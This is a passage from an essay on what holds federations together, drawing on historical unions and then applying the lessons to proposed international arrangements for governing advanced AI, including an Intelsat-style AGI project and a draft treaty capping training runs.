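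Discretion over grants can weaken elections as well as states. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, describes a strategy called tragic brilliance, in which a ruling party pays for water, roads and schools only where voters support it. People everywhere still owe national taxes, so a town that votes for the opposition pays for services that other towns receive. Many voters then support the ruling party even if they prefer another. American courts have so far made this harder by insisting that the president follow the terms Congress sets. States with large revenues of their own can also more easily afford to refuse.

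In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump called about 4,000 members of California's National Guard into federal service over the governor's objection. That autumn he tried to deploy the Guard in Oregon and Illinois, whose governors also objected. Texas's Republican governor agreed to send troops to Illinois.

On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let the National Guard deployment in Illinois go ahead. Federal law lets the president call up the Guard when "regular forces" cannot execute federal law. The Court thought the phrase probably meant the professional military, so the president would first need legal authority to use soldiers for law enforcement in Illinois. Trump announced on 31 December that the Guard would leave Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. But the ruling was preliminary, and the Insurrection Act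 gives presidents broader powers to use troops during unrest.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI laws. Supporters argued that developers could not work under fifty different sets of rules. Opponents pointed out that Congress had no comprehensive law to replace the states' laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

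Trump then pursued some of the same goals without Congress. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funds. The department set up a task force for these lawsuits in January 2026. An executive order cannot itself override a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

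Madison expected the states to unite against an attack on their powers. They did so over the proposed ban on state AI laws, which would have taken power from every state. But when the president sent troops to states with Democratic governors, several Republican-led states backed him in court. A centre faces much weaker resistance when it targets only some members and has allies among the others.

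### What if voters want a stronger centre?

Some loss of state power may reflect what people want. Madison accepted that citizens might come to trust the centre more if it clearly governed better, and thought they should be free to do so. A rule that nobody could change would be a poor safeguard, since cars, broadcasting and pollution created problems that crossed borders. Central power can also protect people from their own state. In 1963 President Kennedy took control of Alabama's National Guard to enforce school desegregation against a governor who opposed it. Bednar counts this among the more severe federal encroachments, but few people would now want the governor to have won.

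Switzerland is the best evidence that voters can consent to centralization. The centre usually gained a new power only after an amendment had won a majority of both voters and cantons, and some proposals failed. In the United States, Congress and the courts made most of the changes. Voters could replace the politicians responsible, but Bednar's model shows why re-electing them may not mean that voters approved of the encroachment.

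Even real consent has limits. A national majority may want a uniform rule that most people in one member oppose, and a federation exists partly to protect that member. Voters also decide on one power at a time, so they may have good reasons for each transfer without ever considering whether they want a centre with all those powers together. Swiss voters could have returned powers to the cantons, but in 160 years none of the policy scores moved back.

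## How much depends on circumstances and not on the constitution?

Dardanelli and colleagues measured how far six federations had centralized, and constitutional features explained little of it. An older, more sweeping argument is that constitutions matter less than the dangers a union's members face. The American record fits that argument, since the states met about half of Congress's quotas while fighting Britain and almost none of the quota for 1786, when they were at peace.

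### Riker's bargain

The American political scientist William Riker set out this argument in 1964. He saw a federation as a bargain between politicians who want to expand their territory without conquest and others who give up some independence. They make this bargain to meet a military threat or to take advantage of a military or diplomatic opportunity. Bednar (2007), in *An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism*, describes it as a deal between a strong state and a weak one. Both fear some outside force more than they fear each other, and the strong state is not quite strong enough to intimidate the weak one into submission.

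According to *Riker federalism in handbook of political science*, a reader's summary of a later work, Riker found four features in every federation since 1787. Three of them were a threat or opportunity, a successful example to copy, and an earlier association among the members, for instance as parts of one empire.

Niou and Ordeshook object in *Alliances versus Federations* that Riker's condition does not explain why threatened states sometimes form an alliance instead of a federation. This gap is serious because most states have had an enemy at some time and few have federated, so the condition rules out very little. Letting an opportunity count in place of a threat makes the condition even looser.

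Parent (2011), in *Uniting States*, proposes stricter conditions. He calls voluntary unions "balancing coalitions of last resort", and Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, quotes his requirement that the threat be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". Each condition makes sense. An alliance is enough against a mild threat, while an invasion already under way leaves no time to merge governments. States can wait out a danger they expect to pass, and states that do not feel threatened will not want to share the burden.

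A union can break up when a threat fades, as Gran Colombia, one of Parent's cases, did. It united what are now Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador and Panama during their war against Spain, and it had broken up by 1831, five years after the last Spanish garrisons in South America surrendered.

Schwartz replies that Parent claims to have examined every relevant case but wrongly left some out, such as the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958. Schwartz argues that threats inside a country and leaders' personal incentives can also produce a union, and Syria's leaders did fear a communist takeover at home. The case is evidence against the claim that only outside threats create voluntary unions. But Syria left after three and a half years, so the case doesn't show that unions without such threats last.

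### America, Switzerland and Europe

The American states drafted the Articles of Confederation in 1777, when they faced their greatest danger, yet the Articles gave Congress hardly any power. The states wrote a much stronger constitution four years after the war ended. Supporters of the threat theory point out that Britain still had troops in forts on American soil and that Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade. Parent's version of the theory fits this timing better than Riker's, because these dangers were lasting and left time to negotiate.

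The American states did not face foreign threats equally. In 1786 seven northern states voted to let the country's negotiator give up the use of the Mississippi for decades in return for a trade treaty with Spain, which infuriated the South. People also wanted a stronger centre for reasons that had little to do with foreign enemies, such as Congress's empty treasury and Shays' Rebellion.

Fear of Austria helped to bring the Swiss cantons together in the Middle Ages. The theory that outside threats unite states fits later Swiss history less well. The cantons of the old Confederacy failed to fight together in 1798, when the danger was greatest. The drafters of 1848 may have worried about later intervention, but they got their chance because revolutions in Paris, Vienna and Berlin kept the great powers too busy to interfere. The resulting union is also hard to call voluntary, since it followed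 a civil war and bound the cantons that had voted against it.

In the EU's case, the theory best explains the lack of a common army. Six western European governments signed a treaty to create one in 1952, during the Korean War. The French National Assembly refused to approve it in August 1954, after Stalin had died and the fighting in Korea had stopped. West Germany joined NATO, the American-led alliance, the following year. On a widely held view, American protection then let Europe integrate without an army of its own, because it deterred the Soviet Union and reassured France that a rearmed Germany would not dominate its neighbours.

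This does not explain why protected states went on to accept direct effect and primacy, which no alliance requires. The gains from trade are a more likely reason. Parent's book describes European integration as apparently reaching a "glass ceiling", which has proved fairly accurate on military matters.

Europe has since become a better test of the theory. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and President Trump has made American protection less certain. In 2025 the EU created a €150 billion fund to lend members money for defence, but their armies are still national. Members also disagree about where the danger lies. IR Review's *The United States of Europe* (2026) notes that Hungary declined to condemn Trump's threats over Greenland, and that Hungary's foreign minister called the issue a bilateral matter.

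### Two weak unions

The Dutch Republic and the West Indies Federation make a useful comparison because both had a weak centre and one very large member.

| | Dutch Republic | West Indies Federation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1579–1795 | 1958–1962 |
| Members | Seven provinces | Ten British island territories |
| Largest member | Holland, with roughly two-fifths of the people | Jamaica, with about half |
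| Its voting power | One vote in seven | 17 of 45 seats in the lower house |
| Its share of members' contributions | About 58% | About 43% |
| Outside danger | Spain, then France and at times England | None; Britain handled defence |

The Dutch provinces had to agree unanimously on war, peace and contributions to the common budget. Their delegates took instructions from home, and the provinces often paid late. Yet the republic won its independence from Spain, and the Hoover Institution counts it as the richest nation in the world from the late sixteenth century to the middle of the seventeenth. Holland was so rich and had so much to lose that it benefited from paying most of the cost whatever the others did, much as Dougherty's model would predict.

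The republic's internal crises tended to come when foreign danger eased. In 1650, two years after peace with Spain, Holland began dismissing troops that the other provinces wanted to keep. William II, the prince who commanded the army, arrested six of Holland's leaders and marched on Amsterdam. He died that autumn, and Holland left his office vacant until the French invaded in 1672. After the long wars with France ended in 1713, the provinces fell so far behind on their payments that the common treasury closed for nine months in 1715. A conference on reform then achieved almost nothing. Yet the union lasted another eighty years, so habit and shared commercial interests must have helped hold it together.

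The West Indies Federation had two of Riker's features, a common imperial past and plenty of federations to copy, but no enemy. It could not tax incomes for its first five years, and most of its revenue came from a levy on the islands. Jamaicans feared that a stronger federal government would tax them to support smaller islands more than 1,500 kilometres away. Britain had already indicated that Jamaica could become independent alone, which made leaving easier. In September 1961, 54 per cent of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Eric Williams, the premier of Trinidad, remarked that one from ten leaves nought, and Trinidad left too.

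Spain accounts for only part of the difference. Holland lived by trade and needed the provinces around it as a buffer, while Jamaica did little business with the other islands. But these are also circumstances, and it is hard to find anything in the Dutch constitution that would have saved the West Indian federation.

### When one region outweighs the rest

The size of the largest member is partly a circumstance and partly a choice, because the founders of a union can sometimes redraw its internal borders. In *Divided We Stand*, the American political scientist Henry Hale compared federations that existed between the Second World War and 2004 and deliberately linked at least one region to an ethnic group. He asked whether each had a core ethnic region, meaning one with either a majority of the country's people or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than that of the next largest region.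 Serbia qualified in Yugoslavia, with 42 per cent of the population to Croatia's 20.

Seven of the fourteen federations with a core region collapsed, while none of the thirteen without one did. A federation counts as collapsed if the centre lost control of more than half of its minority regions for at least a year, or if a civil war of at least a year suspended normal government. The secession of one region among many does not count as collapse, so Malaysia is classed as having survived the loss of Singapore in 1965.

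Hale gives three reasons why a core region is dangerous, and the Soviet Union illustrates all of them. First, such a region can become a rival government. In June 1990 the Russian Republic, which had over half the Soviet population, declared that its laws overrode Soviet ones. It then broke up the Soviet state bank by offering to recognise local managers as owners of their branches if they registered with a new Russian central bank. Second, the centre's promises to minorities become less credible, because the core region may be able to force the centre to break them. Before Ukraine voted for independence in December 1991, its leader was asking whether Russian-dominated institutions could defend the other republics. Third, people in the core region can easily picture it as a separate country, since it already has borders and a government.

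The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If seven collapses had been distributed at random among 27 federations, all seven would have been in the group with core regions only about once in 260 times. But the cases are not independent. Nigeria and Pakistan each appear more than once, and the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up as communist rule ended. Counting those three as a single collapse raises the probability to about one in 67.

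Some of Hale's coding is also questionable. He counts only countries with some democracy, so the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia enter the sample in 1990, shortly before they broke up. Both had survived for decades under communist parties with the same core regions. A core region may therefore be most dangerous when a central government that has relied on coercion suddenly allows elections. Hale acknowledges that Pakistan's civil war of 1971 counts as a collapse only if one includes the violence after the army surrendered.

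Later evidence is mixed. Serbia and Montenegro, which Hale listed as a surviving federation with a core region, separated in 2006. But Hale also observed that no federation with a core region had come close to lasting twenty years, and two such federations, Belgium and Bosnia, have now lasted more than thirty. Ethiopia has no core region, and Hale's definition would probably still count it as having survived the war in Tigray, because normal government continued in most of the country. That war probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, so a federation can count as surviving even when its people suffer a catastrophe.

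### One constitution, two kinds of centre

Post-Soviet Russia suggests that a constitution's text may settle little. According to The Moscow Times' *A Brief History of Russian Federalism*, the central government in the early 1990s lacked the resources to win loyalty in all 89 regions, so President Boris Yeltsin offered their leaders as much autonomy as they could handle. Some ignored federal law. Yeltsin signed separate treaties with dozens of regions, and these gave the strongest regions tax privileges.

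Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, placed the regions under seven presidential envoys and removed the governors from the upper house of parliament. From 2005 he in effect appointed the governors himself. He did this under the constitution of 1993, which had also been in force for most of Yeltsin's presidency. The price of oil had risen from about $13 a barrel in 1998 to nearly $100 in 2008, which gave the centre money to reward and punish with.

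De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, apply their model of federal bargains to this history. They suggest that when the centre is too strong, it can take so much that members no longer gain from the union. They also see strong parallels between Russia and the United States under the Articles, when the centre was too weak. Putin's control may have been less complete than it looked. PONARS Eurasia's *New Challenges to Russian Federalism*, written while he was prime minister, found that regional elites professed loyalty in public but kept bargaining informally.

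### Why the evidence is hard to read

A constitution's effects are hard to isolate because the constitution is a product of circumstances. Suppose 100 countries have bitter ethnic conflicts and 100 do not, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second will break up whatever constitutions they adopt. Suppose also that 80 of the divided countries and 20 of the others choose ethnic federalism. Then 42 of the 100 federations will break up, compared with 18 of the 100 other countries. Ethnic federalism will seem to more than double the risk of breakup, although it has no effect.

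Difficult circumstances may explain ethnofederalism's poor reputation. Anderson (2014), in *Ethnofederalism*, finds that it has succeeded more often than not since 1945. *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict* compares it with the alternatives available in the same countries and concludes that where it failed, no other institutions could plausibly have succeeded. If that is right, these unions failed because of their circumstances. But judging what could plausibly have worked means guessing about constitutions that nobody tried.

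Scholars also write far more about the United States and Switzerland than about the Mali Federation, which joined Senegal to what is now Mali in 1960 and broke up two months after independence. A feature that the famous survivors share may have been just as common among forgotten unions. Designers can also get credit for outcomes that were due to luck. *If Hamilton and Madison were merely lucky* points out that the two men did not fully appreciate how much political parties would do to integrate the union they had designed.

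### What a new design can change

Showing that institutions matter requires cases in which the rules changed and little else did. The United States is the best one. Americans had the same ports and merchants in 1790 as in 1786, but Congress could now tax imports directly. By the end of 1791 federal duties had brought in about $4.4 million, whereas the last big requisition had raised almost nothing. Recovering trade accounts for part of the increase, but far from all of it.

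In Nigeria, the Northern Region had about 55 per cent of the population at independence in 1960. As the country headed for civil war in May 1967, its military ruler, Yakubu Gowon, divided the four regions into twelve states, six of them in the North. Three days later the Eastern Region declared independence as Biafra, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. The government won and kept creating states, and Nigeria now has 36. Hale credits the change from regions to states with calming minorities' fears of the North and turning many ambitious politicians towards local disputes.

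Nigeria has not broken down on that scale again, though Filippov and colleagues cite an estimate that ethnic and religious clashes killed more than 10,000 people in the three years after military rule ended in 1999. The new borders may have helped prevent another such breakdown, but so may other circumstances. Soldiers ruled for most of the three decades after the war, the central government controlled the oil money, and many Nigerians remembered Biafra.

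Hale also compares the Soviet Union with the Russian Federation. Most Russians in the new federation lived in 57 ordinary regions instead of one giant republic. The leaders of these regions complained about Moscow much as Yeltsin had complained about the Soviet centre, but they had no common institution to rally around, and Moscow could buy off or punish them one by one. Hale found no politician who proposed an independent Russia made up of these regions alone. However, the conditions were not really similar, because by Hale's figures ethnic Russians made up about 85 per cent of the new federation but only about half of the Soviet population.

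Czechoslovakia split at the end of 1992 even though its circumstances were fairly good. According to Filippov and colleagues, its economic and ethnic conflicts were arguably much milder than those of some federations that survived. Majorities of both Czechs and Slovaks wanted to keep the federation, according to Hale, but it had only two members, and their governments could not agree on economic reform. The outcome might have been different if institutions had forced the two leaders to face voters in both republics.

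Filippov and colleagues also give a practical reason to concentrate on institutions. The founders of a federation can choose its rules but cannot remake its culture or economy. This is good advice, though it does not show that the rules are powerful. Bednar suggests that the rules may become powerful with time. As people see a federation at work, they may come to agree on where the centre's authority ends and punish a government that goes well beyond that limit. A union that began as a bargain against an enemy could therefore last after the threat has gone.

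Threats and interests seem to matter most to whether states accept a common authority at all. Once they have, its design can greatly affect whether it raises money and how it copes with a shock. The American customs duties raised money at once, but the states had refused them for most of the 1780s.

### No enemy outside

A worldwide union would have no outside enemy, since every state would be a member or a potential member. Its supporters sometimes hope that a shared danger, such as nuclear war or climate change, could unite states instead. Baratta (2026), a historian who has long worked in the world federalist movement, reports a consensus that present political conditions are plainly against such a union.

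A shared danger can make cooperation as valuable as a common enemy does, but it gives members less reason to stay. A Dutch province that left the union in 1600 would have faced Spain alone, but a state that leaves an agreement to restrain a dangerous technology still benefits from the others' restraint, and may gain an advantage by building what they have given up. Parent's condition of symmetry is also hard to meet. Governments can disagree about how serious the danger is, and each may suspect that a rival wants limits mainly to stay ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a plan to preserve the American monopoly.

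The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a better result, and every country has joined it. It restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing trade, even though no enemy threatened those countries. But substitutes were fairly cheap, and no government expected the chemicals to help it win a war. A state that hoped to gain a military advantage by leaving might accept a much heavier penalty.

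## Could states use a federal design to enforce limits on AI?

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons after 1945, because a state that secretly kept a few bombs while its rivals disarmed could have dominated them. Deudney wants states to bind one another through arms control and shared institutions. The historian Campbell Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that only a world state would be enough.

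### Mutual restraint or a world state

According to Craig, Deudney objects to a world state for two reasons. A tyrannical world state could kill its own citizens, who would have nowhere to flee. A world state is also unnecessary, because ordinary states concentrate force partly to face foreign enemies, and a worldwide union would have none. The union's founders could therefore deny it the means of repression from the start.

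Craig replies that a union without a monopoly of war-making weapons could not make a nuclear power obey. Nuclear weapons are easy to hide, so a government that gives them up needs to be sure that every other government has too. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough. An agency that offered more certainty would need the power to search anywhere and overpower any violator, and Craig thinks that power would make it hierarchical, whatever its founders intended.

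Craig's main evidence is the American plan for atomic control. Its first version would have gradually transferred atomic materials and know-how to a United Nations agency. After news of Soviet spying, the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, hardened the terms. The United States would hand over nothing until inspections were complete, and no country could veto Security Council action against a violator. The Americans knew the Soviet Union already had a secret atomic project, so accepting the plan would have exposed Stalin to punishment. Most of the inspectors and soldiers would also have come from the United States and its allies. For the same reason, Craig expects Russia and China to reject Deudney's order as a "Pax Americana".

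This history shows that governments care a lot about who would run a common authority. But it is equally strong evidence against a world state, which neither superpower would have accepted. Craig calls for a compromise among the great powers without explaining how they could reach one. Weaker agreements have had some success. From 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed thousands of missiles under treaties with inspections. But each kept enough to deter the other, so neither could have won a war by cheating a little.

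Whether Craig's argument applies to AI therefore depends on how easily a government could hide a dangerous project and how much it could gain from one. Training an advanced model has so far taken thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a warhead. But a secret project that succeeded might give its owner a much bigger advantage than a few hidden bombs.

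### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has made an unusually detailed proposal for a joint international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would give America's allies real influence over a few decisions and let the United States make the rest. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, sets out the plan and includes a draft treaty. Forethought's overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), calls the proposal work in progress.

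MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains its voting rules. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the original terms kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them, and from 1973 its share could not exceed 40 per cent.

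The AGI project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved and supervised them.

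The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development, but the project would then be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. It would eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so the plan restrains competition more than it restrains the technology.

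Countries that stayed outside the project but stopped training the most advanced models would be "in good standing". They would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries outside the project would lose AI-related trade.

| Shareholder | Equity | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
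| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries yes, companies no |

Votes are allocated by equity, and most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions include the choice of company, the limits on what values the AI may have, the release of a model and amendments to the treaty. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

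### Who could pass or block what

Suppose first that every share carries a vote. The United States can pass any ordinary decision alone, but for a major one it needs five other founders and almost 15 more percentage points of the vote. The United States can block any major decision, as can any four founders. The eight allies cannot pass anything against the United States, even if every other shareholder joins them, because together they would have only 48 per cent.

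The nine founders hold 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need to pass a major decision, so nobody else can stop them if they all agree. China could buy the whole 23 per cent on offer and still not be able to block them, even with the support of every country in good standing. But if the eight allies split their 15 per cent equally and one dissents, the founders fall to about 65 per cent and need outside votes.

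The result changes if some shares carry no vote. Companies cannot vote, and Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing cannot vote either. The plan does not specify whether non-voting shares still count towards the total. If they do not count, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes if the voting shares make up 78 per cent of the equity or less.

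| Shares that count | Their total | American share of the votes | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 68% | Yes |
| Founders and later buyers, if all are countries | 90 | 58% | No |
| All shares | 100 | 52% | No |

The founders would probably be the only voters at first, because the project would sell the remaining equity in stages. The allies' main protection would then be the rule that six founders must agree. That rule is in MacAskill's summary of the plan, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone.

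The plan also divides physical control of the data centres. Half would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the centres down. It is unclear whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the whole project, much as New York once blocked a federal import duty.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a more exact arrangement, in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them coded messages. If nine founders had keys and the data centres needed six messages, any four founders could stop them by withholding theirs.

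The founders would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and each would keep a part. Unlocking the weights would take six founders, so six allies could do it without the United States, but they would not have the votes to deploy the model.

### Would the founders keep the bargain?

The project would have a better source of money than Congress had in the 1780s, since it could sell AI services. But it would need large contributions first. MacAskill thinks a single training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members paid in proportion to their equity, the eight allies would owe at least $150 billion for that run.

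The ban on large training runs would bind governments, and each government would have to enforce it on its own companies. Congress's requisitions had the same weakness. A member that let a company cheat might lose access to the best chips, which is a stronger penalty than Congress had. The founders could also follow the EU in letting the project, or a competing company, sue violators in national courts.

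The United States would dominate the project. It has about 45 per cent of the founders' combined population, compared with Japan's 16 per cent. That gap is wide enough to make the United States a core region by Hale's definition, although Hale studied ethnic federations. Holland paid an even larger share of the Dutch Republic's common costs but had only one vote in seven.

The draft treaty has no clause on leaving. A small founder that left would lose its right to buy advanced chips, while the United States would still have half of the data centres and most of the leading AI companies. Leventoglu and colleagues found that a weaker state may need a usable right to leave before it will join a stronger one. Under this treaty, allies would have to rely on the shutdown switches instead, because leaving would not protect them from an AI system they had helped to build.

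In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, a centre keeps its promises because it would lose the members' future payments if it cheated. This suggests a deeper problem with enforcing limits on AI. A government that seized the first superintelligent system might never need its partners again, so they could not deter it by threatening to withdraw later and would have to make the seizure itself impossible.

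That is the purpose of the switches and the divided weights, but both have weak points. American soldiers could enter any data centre on American soil, and engineers there might find a way round the switches. The chips have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so encryption protects a stored model better than one in use. And if a crisis forced the founders to decide quickly whether to stop the machines, some of the allies might not want to use the switches because a rival could catch up.

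MacAskill intends the treaty to be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, and the United States gave up much of its power. But the United States still needed its allies' consent after it had satellites, and AGI might remove that need.

### A treaty to cap training

States could try to prevent superintelligence by treaty instead of building it jointly. Many such proposals borrow from arms control, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains one of the most detailed, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would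 probably kill everyone.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's plan requires approval. Runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of the chips common in 2025 (about $500,000 worth) must keep it in a monitored facility.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Draft treaty |
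|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build AGI jointly and stop competitors | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
| Who decides | Shareholders, with the United States dominant | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Money | Investment, later profits | Contributions from the two powers |
| Physical control | Shared switches and divided weights | Monitored chips and resident inspectors |
| Main penalty | Loss of AI-related trade | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack |

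A cap on computing would not be enough by itself, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the treaty began. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

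A government can count chips more easily than it can check what researchers are working on. To check research, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers, auditors inside high-risk organisations and checks on where former AI researchers work. Small groups with ordinary computers would be the hardest to catch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how such checks could work and notes that who carries them out affects both security and political support.

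The draft largely avoids the "Pax Americana" problem by giving the United States and China equal power. They form an Executive Council, which they may enlarge and which acts only by consensus. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system. But a surprise inspection of a suspected site also needs the council's consensus, so either power could veto an inspection of its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The resident inspectors and each country's spies would partly make up for this.

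Armed force backs these procedures. Any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, though normally only after trying sanctions and other peaceful measures. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if it was limited and necessary. This might work against a weak state, as it did when German troops occupied Holstein in 1863. But Hamilton objected that coercing a member means war, and against the United States or China it would be a war between nuclear powers.

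The treaty would therefore depend on both great powers wanting to keep it. Scher and colleagues think both would want to if their leaders understood that whoever won a race to superintelligence would die along with the losers. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. But a government might cheat if it believed it could control superintelligence and benefit from it, even if the other government expected a disaster.

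The treaty's restrictions could also expand, because the technical body may propose changes to the training limits and to the definition of forbidden research. In urgent cases, its head can impose changes for thirty days, after which they need the approval of the United States and China. Other members have no vote. This process lets the treaty keep up with the technology, but it also lets two governments add limits that everyone else must obey. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they think leaving superintelligence to a handful of people would threaten freedom more.

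In November 2025 they believed their plan would work technically if governments adopted it then, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. Their draft mainly controls AI training. Once someone has trained a system that can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

### When an AI project becomes a government

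Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how an international project might prevent one country from controlling AGI and still end up ruling the world. The project would decide whose instructions its AGI followed. If the AGI rapidly improved itself into superintelligence, the project could quickly automate most of the economy, build an army or disarm its rivals without bloodshed. Its board would then have the final say over everyone, even if nobody had intended to create a world government.

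Whether one AI project could become far more powerful than its rivals depends on how fast AI improves itself and how far the project can take that improvement without outside help. If progress were slower, or rivals caught up within months, the project would remain one powerful organisation among several. Forethought considers rapid progress fairly likely but not certain.

It concludes that the risk makes several features more desirable, including control by governments instead of a company, a coalition of democracies instead of one country, and temporary rules. It also favours fixed votes, so that no country could gain power by increasing its human or digital population.

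Adding members to a coalition improves the checks inside its project but weakens those outside it. Forethought observes that other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would find it harder to restrain a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain, so a coalition is safer only if its internal checks work.

The excluded countries would also have little reason to trust the project. The nine founders have only about 9 per cent of the world's population. MacAskill calls this unjust but thinks a broader project would not be feasible, because the United States would have to give up too much power.

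Forethought adds that including everyone might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 per cent agreed. But survey answers do not show how governments would vote on a board. Several governments with different interests might also check one another, whatever their citizens thought of strong leaders.

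Forethought wants to offer outsiders a share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Making those promises credible would be hard, because outsiders would have no keys to the data centres and a project with superintelligence would not need their goodwill. China might reasonably prefer to build its own system or sabotage the project. Craig made a similar prediction about a nuclear order led by the United States.

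### Time, money and political will

Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that governments could set up an Intelsat for AGI in time. It would need a new treaty and enormous public funding, and it would not stop rivals by itself. Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from setting up its own satellite organisation in 1971, though that one remained small. Governments took about two years to negotiate Intelsat's first agreement, which is a long time in AI. Settling the text of the permanent agreement took a little over two more years, and it took effect almost two years after that.

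Bostrom suggests letting people and governments around the world buy shares in AI companies. This could start immediately under existing company law, and foreign investors would have less reason to want the companies to fail. But the host government could still seize a company or rewrite the law, so his plan also gives foreign countries shutdown keys. Shareholders who want profits may also resist limits on what the company builds.

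The United States would also need a reason to share power over an industry it leads. MacAskill hopes the allies could offer money, talent and secure supplies of chips, or threaten to withhold equipment. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. MacAskill admits such threats seem unlikely today but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close. The plan does not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, as a founding member, to make it easier for China to join.

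The cap on training faces an even higher political barrier, since both great powers would have to stop work they regard as vital. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist and propose starting with confidence-building measures. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September 2026. They agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). A notification system would not limit either country's AI work, but it could give the two governments practice in sharing the kind of information that inspections would require.

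### The rules in force in late 2026

No binding agreement between states limits how capable an AI system may become. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. *Governance by Design* (2026) explains that the treaty sets out general principles, which each party carries out through its own laws. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed it, but it binds only countries that ratify it. It does not cover national defence, and it provides for reports and meetings instead of inspections and fines. It resembles a confederation even weaker than the American one, since its centre cannot demand money or troops.

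States have not agreed on binding limits for autonomous weapons either. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still urging governments to begin treaty negotiations that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The EU has gone much further. Its AI Act applies directly to companies, including foreign ones that offer their models in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers itself, without waiting for a member government to act or someone to sue.

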